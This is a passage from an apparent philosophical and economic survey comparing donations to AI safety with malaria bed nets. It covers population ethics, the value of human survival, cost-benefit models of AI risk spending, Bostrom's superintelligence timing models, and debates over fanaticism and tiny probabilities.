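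Thomas illustrates the danger with Adam, who represents the present generation and has a welfare of 10. Adam's generation can be the last, or it can be followed by Eve and Cain, who have good lives, and Abel, whose life is slightly bad at −1. If only complaints matter, Abel's complaint means that nobody should follow Adam. By the same logic, if 1% of the 10^14 people in the restricted estimate had bad lives, the donor's billion would create ten million such lives in expectation, and the happy lives would not offset them. On this version of the asymmetry, a risky future looks worse than no future, and preventing extinction may be harmful.

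Thomas is not convinced by that conclusion and borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert between reasons that *require* an act and reasons that merely *justify* it. No one is required to create Eve and Cain because their lives would be good, but the good in their lives can make it permissible to risk creating Abel. Pummer proposes a similar view in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, on which happiness gives us a permitting reason to create a life and suffering a requiring reason not to. This removes the argument for extinction but does not restore the donor's duty to prevent it.

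The question is harder when adding people makes someone else worse off. Suppose Adam's welfare must fall from 10 to 9 so that three happy people can exist. "Hard" versions of the asymmetry forbid this sacrifice, while "soft" versions permit it without requiring it. In the donor's case, the people made worse off are the children the nets would have saved. A hard view forbids sacrificing them merely so that more people will exist later, while a soft view permits either choice.

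Thomas works out one complete theory, a wide and hard one, for choices between two options. It adds up three things:

- the change in welfare for people who exist whichever option is chosen;
- the difference in welfare between equal numbers of people who exist in only one of the options;
- the misery of any surplus people in the larger population, if their lives are bad overall.

When outcomes are uncertain, expected numbers and expected welfare replace actual ones. If humanity's descendants have a 60% chance of averaging 50 and a 40% chance of averaging −50, their expected welfare is positive and the surplus counts for nothing. If the chances are 45% and 55%, their expected welfare is −5 each, which over 10^14 lives outweighs everything else. A fairly small change in the odds can therefore shift the far future from having no weight to counting overwhelmingly against survival.

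The second item on the list matters for AI takeover. If conscious AI systems replaced humanity in similar numbers, one population would take the place of another, with no surplus. Successors averaging 40 instead of 50 would then count as a loss of ten units for each of 10^14 lives. On this theory, the absence of future people after an extinction that leaves the world empty is little loss, but a populous AI future that goes somewhat worse than ours would have is an astronomical one. Thomas concludes that a great many versions of the asymmetry support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives. A *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper contains a related fallback argument that giving superintelligent AI the right values lowers the chance of a future with many bad lives, whether or not missing happy lives are a loss. Work on the values of AI systems can therefore still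 have large stakes even if preventing extinction as such does not.

### Reasons that do not count lives

If an AI system persuaded everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, and the last generation lived out its life in comfort, some people would think nothing bad had happened. They hold an *equivalence view*, on which extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in bringing it about. People who think the peaceful ending would still be terrible hold a *further-loss view*, of which the total view is one example. *Pro-extinctionists* think a world without people would be better, because of human suffering or the damage people do to nature, though nearly all of them condemn killing anyone to bring it about. All three groups have reason to fear a violent AI takeover, but they disagree about whether the absence of people afterwards would make it worse.

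*What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) uses contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject, to reach an equivalence view about the wrongness of extinction. Finneron-Burns considers four objections to extinction and accepts two, the pain or death of existing people and their psychological trauma. She rejects the loss of future births and the loss of civilisation because nobody could object to either on their own behalf. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) challenges the treatment of merely possible people that this reasoning depends on.

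Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* argues against equivalence views on the grounds that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon, but others will outlive them. Some philosophers think this difference matters because of the number of flourishing lives to come. Others think humanity is itself worth conserving, so they do not need to count unborn lives at all. Frick holds that humanity has value for its own sake, as great works of art and natural wonders do, and that the right response is to want it to continue in a flourishing state. Samuel Scheffler stresses attachment. People who value music, friendship or a tradition want it to last, and extinction would end all of these.

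Jonathan Bennett saw no reason to create people for the sake of their happiness, but he still thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it involves long endeavours that are not yet complete. Knutzen develops this into a theory about projects with a goal, such as the attempt to understand nature. Scheffler's values would be satisfied if culture stayed as it is for ever, whereas Bennett thought humanity should make progress towards its goals. Knutzen argues that reaching them could be meaningful even if it made nobody happier. A future in which people found a unified theory of physics, or learned how common intelligent life is, would have something that an equally happy future without those discoveries lacked.

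Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that extinction would wrong people in past generations who gave life, limb or livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it takes to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument rests on the unsupported assumption that people benefit from coming into existence. If the second criticism is right, the appeal to the past depends on the premise it was meant to replace. Kaczmarek and Beard have answered both criticisms, and the exchange is unresolved.

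These reasons weaken one popular argument for the total view, which takes people's aversion to extinction as proof that missing lives are a loss. Knutsson, citing the philosopher Christopher Meacham, replies that thought experiments about extinction also stir up feelings about species, cultures and knowledge. The aversion also doesn't fully match the sum of happiness. In work described by Queen's University, Owen Clifton notes that a huge dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia, yet losing the utopia seems terrible and losing the dystopia does not.

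Fanciullo argues the opposite, that humanity has no value beyond the welfare of its members. The argument uses a series of possible futures. In the first, every life is just barely not worth living, and each later future improves one more life until all are just barely worth living. Extinction is better than the first future and worse than the last. If humanity's existence has extra value, that value will make some future with more bad than good in it count as better than extinction. Defenders of the extra value can avoid this by saying that it disappears whenever welfare is negative overall, but Fanciullo considers this restriction arbitrary. *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) finds that many views escape the objection if they treat humanity's value as conditional from the start, though they face a further challenge.

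Some philosophers doubt that impartial reasons favour a longer future. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that it does not matter when exactly humanity disappears. Handfield, in *A good exit*, thinks the main reasons to delay extinction will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations, while impartial reasons will probably end up favouring earlier extinction. Such attachments can justify great efforts to survive, but they are a poor basis for an argument that donors should set aside their other attachments.

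### How heavy these reasons would have to be

Those who argue that humanity has extra value rarely say how much. The donor's comparison shows how much extra value is needed for AI safety to match the nets. If the billion lowers the risk by one part in 100,000, a catastrophe would have to be as bad as 18 billion deaths. Someone who thinks that losing all culture, science and human continuity is as bad as the deaths of everyone alive would put the total at 16 billion, just short of that. If the starting risk is 5% and the billion removes 1% of it, the threshold falls to 360 million deaths, and the same person should rate AI safety about 44 times as highly as the nets.

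A thousandfold lead would require much more. Even with the 5% risk, the catastrophe would have to be as bad as 360 billion deaths, so the loss of culture and continuity would have to be about 44 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. Someone could hold this view, but the arguments from art, science and past sacrifice do not establish anything so precise. Assuming a larger future population does not help either. Knutzen points out that the value of finishing a project is bounded, since a project can be finished only once, whereas the value of adding happy lives has no upper limit. Some of the value of finishing projects might also survive human extinction if AI successors carried on the work of science.

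Religious ethics may give survival more weight. Riedener argues in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* that Christian morality largely agrees with effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, that reducing existential risk is extremely important, though for different reasons. That view is still compatible with large duties to the poor. A defender of dominance who doesn't count unborn lives could claim that humanity's survival outranks any number of individual lives. But Fanciullo observes that if no amount of suffering could outweigh humanity's value, we would have to prefer endless generations of misery to extinction.

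## What follows if only people alive now count

If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive today, Greaves and MacAskill's risk reduction of one part in 100,000 would save 82,000 lives in expectation. Each life saved would cost roughly $12,000, compared with $5,500 for nets. On these figures, a donor who gives no weight to unborn lives should choose the nets.

The result is easy to reverse. If the risk is 10% and the $1 billion removes a hundredth of it, AI safety saves 8.2 million living people at about $120 each, 45 times as many as the nets. Without the 10^14 future lives, the ranking depends on the size of the risk and how much of it money can remove, and experts disagree about both. The table gives the cost of saving one living person. Its 0.12% column accounts for the recent growth in AI safety funding, using the logarithmic curve from earlier.

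| Risk that AI kills everyone | Billion removes 1% of the risk | Billion removes 0.12% | Billion removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,000 | $100,000 | $1.2 million |
| 0.38% | $3,200 | $27,000 | $320,000 |
| 3% | $410 | $3,400 | $41,000 |
| 10% | $120 | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| 50% | $24 | $200 | $2,400 |

AI safety beats the nets in eight of the fifteen cases. Superforecasters gave the 0.38% estimate and AI experts gave the 3% estimate in the same tournament. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. The price of the alternative now matters too. If a billion dollars spent on global health would save only one life per $11,000 or so, the opening comparison is almost a tie.

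Some of these estimates overstate how many people alive today would die. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% covers a century, but the average living person has about 40 years left. If the danger is spread evenly over the century, on average about 40% of today's people would still be alive when the catastrophe came, so saving one of them would cost about $30,000. A person-affecting view that includes people who will exist anyway would also count victims born in the meantime. Estimates that include AI takeover need a further correction, because Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill only about half of all living people in expectation.

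Counting years of life instead of lives strengthens the case for nets a little. A young child saved from malaria might live another 60 years, compared with 40 for the average person saved from a catastrophe. The nets' lead in the opening example then grows from 2.2 times to 3.3 times, and AI safety's lead at a 10% risk shrinks from 45 times to 30.

### What a society should pay for its own survival

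American government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, a figure based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this figure to AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Jones also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

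In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. AI poses a one-time risk δ(*x*) of killing everyone at the end of a period of *T* years, and spending lowers that risk. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from present consumption, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts that value because it comes later. Future generations have no weight. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does equal good in either use:

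*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V*

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety spending, multiplied by the value of surviving. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × value of remaining life

The effectiveness term η is the percentage by which the risk falls, relative to its current size, when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption. Jones suggests cautious figures of 0.01 for η, 1% for the risk, and about 180 for the value of life, based on $10 million per life and annual consumption of $56,000. The product of the three is 1.8%, so Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be justified.

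The full version allows for diminishing returns. In its baseline case, AI poses a 1% risk over ten years, money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove at most a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if one future generation as large as the present one also counts. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere between zero and 2%, and the average share was 8.1%.

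In a third of those simulations, the best amount to spend was nothing. In Jones's model, spending is worthwhile only if the product of three numbers is above 1: what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, in years of income (0.6 in the baseline case); the share of that risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5); and the number of years (10). The baseline product is 3. It falls to 0.6 if spending is five times less effective, and to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1%.

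However, Jones's percentages appear too high for the inputs. Giving up 15.8% of consumption for ten years costs each person about $88,000, while reducing the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cause seems to be mismatched units, since the model measures income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption. With matching units, the best share to spend in the baseline case is zero, and the published shares of 15.8% and 8.3% become the answers for risks of 10% and 5% over the decade. The case for very large public spending therefore depends on a risk much higher than 1%, or on spending that is more effective than Jones assumes.

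Jones is far more pessimistic than Greaves and MacAskill about how much risk money can remove. American GDP is about $28 trillion, so on the baseline assumptions the first billion dollars removes about 0.0012% of the risk, roughly 1/800 of the 1% that Greaves and MacAskill suppose. If the risk is 1%, that billion saves about 1,000 living people worldwide, at $1 million each. About one in 25 of them would be American, so the cost per American life is around $25 million, which fails the government's own test.

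### Cost-benefit analysis and the best charity

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a conclusion similar to Jones's with a simpler argument. They consider a package of US policies against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including vaccine development, early detection of new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

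A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of up to nine billion. The package would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounted at their rate of 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone, about $517 billion, would cover the cost.

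The weakest assumption is that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this as a low bar, because the package would have to prevent a catastrophe in just one of every 1,000 worlds that match our present evidence. Their best guess is 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

Shulman and Thornley recommend this kind of analysis partly for political reasons. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. They think a policy based on citizens' own interests would reduce existential risk by almost as much. It would leave out projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges to help civilisation recover, unless citizens were willing to pay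 for them out of concern for the future.

Jones compares safety with what citizens would otherwise buy for themselves, as do Shulman and Thornley. On that test, saving an American life is worth roughly $10 million, about 1,800 times what it costs to save a life with bed nets. A programme can therefore be an excellent public investment and still save far fewer lives per dollar than the best charity. The $400 billion package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, or $80,000 per life saved worldwide. Even if it lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the worldwide figure is $16,000, nearly three times the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

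Parts of the package may be much more cost-effective than the whole. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion of the cost for AI safety and governance. If that money alone lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save lives at $2,000 each, more cheaply than the nets. If it lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points, the cost would be $20,000 per life.

### People who are dying anyway

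Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety far ahead of speed weakens when only existing people count. If none of them will live to enjoy the settlement of space, each would lose an average of perhaps 40 years of life to extinction. Preventing extinction would still be very important, but it would not dominate concerns such as poverty and disease. If technology might let some living people survive for an extremely long time, they would lose a great deal by dying of old age before it arrives.

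*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this point in a set of models. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find ways to stop or reverse ageing. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In the simplest model, people can launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, they live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's annual risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy if:

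(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

If success would give people extremely long lives, launching is worthwhile at any risk below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years, so that people live another 60 instead of 40, launching is still worthwhile at any risk below one in three.

Besides launching now or never, developers could wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk from launching falls by 10% of its current size each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is then when the risk reaches about 19%. Waiting another year would cut the risk by nearly two percentage points, but one person in 40 would die of other causes in the meantime, and the two effects roughly cancel. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is about nine years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best under the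 formula even at 50%, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

### Refining the timing

Bostrom's further assumptions mostly change the length of the wait and still allow large risks. Discounting future years at 3% makes very distant years of life count for less, so the acceptable risk in the example falls from 19% to about 15%. It also extends the wait from nine years to about eleven. Valuing the first extra decades of life more than later ones also favours caution. Assuming better lives after a successful launch favours speed, but only up to a point, because once the future is attractive enough, the chance of reaching it matters most.

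The speed of safety research may also vary. Researchers must work on weaker systems until superintelligence exists. They can then test it directly and perhaps use it to help with their work, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A fixed launch date is less useful when developers can run safety tests, because they should launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

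The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, so giving extra weight to the worst off tends to make the best date earlier. Medical progress without superintelligence would make it later. If people became confident that other research would soon reduce age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year delay would lead to no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would now.

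Bostrom does not derive a policy from these models, and his note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. A badly designed pause could push research into secret military projects, or last so long that nobody ever builds superintelligence. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the forum writer wolajacy (2026), adds that a pause could end the investment boom behind recent progress, which would be hard to restart.

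### Growth as a reason to take risks

Longer lives can justify a much greater risk of extinction than greater wealth can. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year people run it. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with further growth. They should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

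How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption diminishes. If satisfaction rises logarithmically with consumption, they should run the AI for 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. If it diminishes faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start in either case.

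Even infinite wealth adds little if satisfaction has an upper limit. On the more cautious assumption, Jones finds that people should accept at most a 7% risk of extinction in exchange for immediate unlimited consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to about 30%, because extra years of life can directly offset lost years, while extra consumption soon adds very little. Jones's calculation also counts people born later, at a discount, so these thresholds don't reflect only the interests of people alive now.

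In the simpler model, Jones assumes that growth stops when the AI is switched off, which makes switching it off look worse than it is. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, allows ordinary growth of 2% a year to continue without AI. This cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another it means people should never run it.

### Whose gamble it is

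Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, strongly criticises Bostrom's paper for leaving out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction and postpones an analysis that includes them, but Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for which analysis they publish first, especially if policymakers might act on it.

Häggström also argues that the models misrepresent living people, who care about more than their own years of life. Bostrom considers their concern for one another, and suggests that love for grandchildren, which favours waiting, may roughly cancel out love for grandparents, which favours speed. But this leaves out any wish for humanity to continue after everyone alive today has died. In the example that starts with a 50% risk, someone willing to give up only a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations would wait about 20 years instead of nine, which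 would cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Critics online raised further problems. The models treat death as the worst outcome, but living under a cruel ruler with total control could be worse. The simplest model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Many people who might consider the gamble would be horrified by the certain sacrifice. Ordinary medical research might also slow ageing, so superintelligence and a normal lifespan may not be the only options. Bostrom's models allow for this possibility but do not estimate how likely it is.

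Häggström's most distinctive objection is that a launch would impose the risk on everyone without their consent, whereas a patient chooses whether to have risky surgery. He thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, and doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. In *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, Jones raises the related concern that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

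### Safety work and delay

Bostrom's argument counts against delaying AI, but much safety research does not delay it. If research lowers the risk without changing the launch date, everyone alive benefits, and a chance of living for 1,400 years makes their survival worth more. That chance does not by itself put AI safety ahead of bed nets, though, because a child saved from malaria could live to enjoy the same future.

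Campaigning for a pause, however, could cause more deaths among people alive now than it prevents. Suppose a successful launch would end nearly all deaths from disease and ageing, so that each day of delay means about 170,000 more deaths. A project that lowers the risk by one part in 100,000 saves 82,000 living people. If it also delays the launch by more than about twelve hours, and the extra time brings no other gain in safety, the delay causes more deaths than the project prevents. On the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, the same reduction in risk would justify a delay of up to about 16 years.

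## Whether small chances of vast value should decide

Someone with $10,000 to give can buy bed nets and save about two children. If the billion-dollar figures scale down in proportion, the same sum spent on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-10, or one in ten billion. With 10^14 future lives at stake, that is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. But the donation will almost certainly achieve nothing, in which case the two children nets would have saved will have died for no benefit. Expected value favours AI safety by a factor of 5,500, but many people who trust expected value in ordinary decisions stop trusting it at odds like these. Greaves and MacAskill think nobody can yet say with confidence whether that distrust is justified.

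Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging shows where the reasoning can lead. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to repay him by magic with a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal is almost sure the stranger is lying, but if he gives the promise any probability above zero, the stranger can keep adding days until paying has the higher expected value. In a later version by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, the stranger asks for a pint of ale. He says the brewery also makes vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to save humanity from a secret plague.

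### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that refusing such gambles also causes problems. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by a tenth of one per cent.

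| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 23,000 | 10^23,000 | About 1 in 10 billion |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks excellent, but anyone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles must have one of three unattractive features. It may be *reckless*, meaning that for any certain good, and however tiny the chance of winning, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the certain good. Recklessness is nearly the same as *fanaticism*. The ranking may instead be *timid*, meaning that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in the chance of winning it. Or it may be inconsistent, ranking A above B and B above C but not A above C.

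Timidity is harder to accept than it sounds. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes the prize so that it saves 10,000 lives in 99 wins out of 100 and 999 lives in the remaining one. That is surely an improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger prize by ten and cuts the smaller one by a single life. After a thousand changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A person who thinks that no prize could justify a fall from 10% to 9.9% has to deny that every one of those changes is an improvement.

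Even so, fanaticism alone does not give the small donor a reason to choose AI safety, because it implies only that some prize is large enough, not that 10^14 lives is. The devil needs about 23,000 trades to bring the chance down to one in ten billion. If 23,000 equal steps led from saving two lives for certain to the donor's gamble, each would raise the prize by about 0.14% and lower the chance of winning it by 0.1%. Each step would increase expected value, but a cautious person could refuse it without seeming unreasonable. The donor therefore has to assume something close to expected value maximization, which is a stronger assumption than fanaticism.

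### The case for fanaticism and Russell's reply

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for the reckless option without assuming expected value theory. One reason it gives is that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In experiments, jurors convicted as readily on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. Many people also rated an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk.

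Wilkinson also argues that opponents of fanaticism face a stranger problem, because they must sometimes prefer an option while knowing that learning more would remove the preference. This seems absurd. Suppose they judge a risky option no better than a safe one. The total value of the world also includes events that neither option affects, such as life in the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little. With enough uncertainty about those events, the risky option becomes more likely than the safe one to bring the total up to any given level, which makes it better. But if research revealed exactly how happy people in the Indus Valley were, the risky option would again be no better, whatever the answer.

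But Russell (2021) argues in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that fanatics break the same rule. Suppose a game consists of tossing a coin until it lands heads, which saves two lives if it happens on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected total, so the total is infinite, and the game is better than any result it can have. If a second such game has slightly better prizes, it is better than the first. Yet whatever the second game's result, a fanatic who learned it would rather have the first game, still unplayed.

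Russell raises a similar problem for Beckstead and Thomas's objection that timid people must let their choices depend on distant galaxies that nobody can affect. The objection relies on the general principle that adding the same distant population to two options never changes which is better. Call the coin game W, and let X and Y be games with the same odds but one life fewer in every prize, so that W is better than either. An extra coin can link the results so that one of X and Y saves a single life while the other saves one fewer than twice as many lives as W. Together, X and Y then always save exactly twice as many lives as W. The principle still implies that playing W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there, although the two plans save the same number of lives in every case.

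Versions of these principles restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes avoid the contradiction and still support fanaticism. Russell doubts that the restricted versions deserve much trust once the general ones have failed, and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of the remaining views.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton, a modern defender of this view, argues that we live only once, so we never face enough long shots for the wins to make up for the losses. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless choices by different people, and that across all those choices the wins eventually make up for the losses, even for extreme long shots. That works for independent gambles, but gifts to AI safety all depend on the same event. If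 humanity would have survived anyway, or if nothing could have saved it, none of those gifts makes a difference to its survival.

Nick Smith argues that no practical rule can require perfect precision, so people must be free to treat a probability close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson answers that the same tolerance would apply to the new cut-off. Someone allowed to ignore chances below one in a million would then be allowed to ignore chances below two in a million, then three, and eventually all chances.

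It is also unclear what counts as a single outcome. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely, so a rule that ignores unlikely outcomes could ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the most extreme results at either end of the range, except to break ties. But if the cut-off is one in 100,000, a chance just above it can still outweigh any certain good, while a chance just below it counts for almost nothing. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) adds that any method of deciding which unlikely outcomes to ignore either brings back fanatical choices or produces circular preferences.

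The answer for a donor depends on where the cut-off lies. The table shows how large a gift to AI safety must be to lower extinction risk by various amounts, assuming a billion dollars lowers it by one in 100,000. The two middle rows are everyday comparisons from Greaves and MacAskill, not proposed cut-offs.

| Chance | Where it comes from | Gift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Cut-off proposed by the naturalist Buffon in the 18th century | $10 billion |
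| 1 in 1 million | Risk of dying on a 500-mile drive | $100 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | Benefit of a seatbelt on a one-mile drive | $100,000 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton's personal cut-off | 5 cents |

Buffon chose his figure because it was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a danger such men ignore. By that standard, even the billion is too small to count, while by Monton's standard a few coins are enough. Until someone gives a good reason for a particular number, a donor can get either answer by choosing the cut-off.

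### A ceiling on value

Another way to resist the mugger is to deny that the value of a prize can grow without limit. In the version Forethought describes, an outcome's value always rises with total wellbeing but never passes a fixed limit. For any given sacrifice, some chances are then too small to justify it, however large the prize.

A limit on the value of humanity's survival would favour nets over AI safety only if it were low. Since $10,000 saves 1.8 lives when spent on nets, or lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion when spent on AI safety, nets do more good only if survival is worth less than 18 billion lives, or about twice the present population. If the limit were a trillion lives, AI safety would still do 55 times as much good. That limit would make the difference between 10^14 and 10^45 future lives almost irrelevant, but it would leave a strong case for AI safety.

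That calculation limits the value of what the donor adds. Limiting the value of the whole world instead gives stranger results. Suppose that a history containing *n* lives has the value *n*/(*n* + 1 trillion), so that a trillion lives bring it halfway to the maximum. The 120 billion people born so far have brought it to about 11% of the maximum, and another 10^14 would bring it to 99%. If the risk of extinction is 0.1%, AI safety does about 54,000 times as much good as the nets, roughly ten times its lead without a limit. The lead grows because one more life adds almost nothing to a history that already contains 10^14. Nearly nine-tenths of the nets' expected value therefore comes from the one case in a thousand in which humanity dies out early.

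Beckstead and Thomas describe the same effect in a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the past was good, total value is already close to the ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds very little. It may then be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true. Accepting a ceiling on value therefore still commits people to some long shots, even though it lets them reject others.

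### Background uncertainty

Christian Tarsney's approach, which Russell discusses, starts from stochastic dominance, a rule that hardly anyone disputes. Under this rule, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. The rule rarely settles a choice between a gamble and a certainty. For example, it doesn't rank saving one life for certain against a 50% chance of saving three, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one life and the gamble is more likely to save at least two.

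But people also care about the total value of the world, and they are very unsure how much value lies beyond their control. Suppose this background value could be anywhere within a wide range, with nearby levels about equally likely. Saving one life for certain slightly raises the chance that the total reaches any given target. A 50% chance of saving three lives raises it about one and a half times as much. The gamble is more likely to reach any given target, so it is the better option even under a rule that doesn't use expected value. This holds only if the probability of background values falls slowly toward the very high and very low extremes.

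The argument fails when the chance of winning is too small. A gamble that wins one time in ten billion cannot raise the chance of reaching any target by more than one in ten billion. Saving 1.8 lives for certain raises that chance by roughly 1.8 divided by the width of the background range. The background uncertainty must therefore span more than about 18 billion lives before dominance can favour the donor's gamble. Someone with no idea whether other galaxies are inhabited has far more uncertainty than that, so Tarsney's view may well require the small donor to choose AI safety. The range would have to be correspondingly wider for a mugger's promise that deserves a vastly smaller probability.

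Below that point, the gamble is neither better nor worse than the certainty, so people may choose either. This is why Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted". The view also makes the choice between bed nets and AI safety depend on uncertainty about other galaxies. A donor who learned exactly how many happy lives those galaxies contain would no longer have to fund AI safety, so Wilkinson's objection about the Indus Valley applies here too.

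### Risk aversion

A person can take small probabilities seriously and still dislike risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory. The leading alternative, from the philosopher Lara Buchak, starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, *r*(*p*) is smaller than *p*, as with *r*(*p*) = *p*².

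Suppose the choice is between saving ten people for certain and tossing a coin that decides whether nine or eleven survive. Both options have the same expected value. Under Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*², the coin toss is worth 9 + (1/2)² × 2 = 9.5 lives, so saving ten for certain is better.

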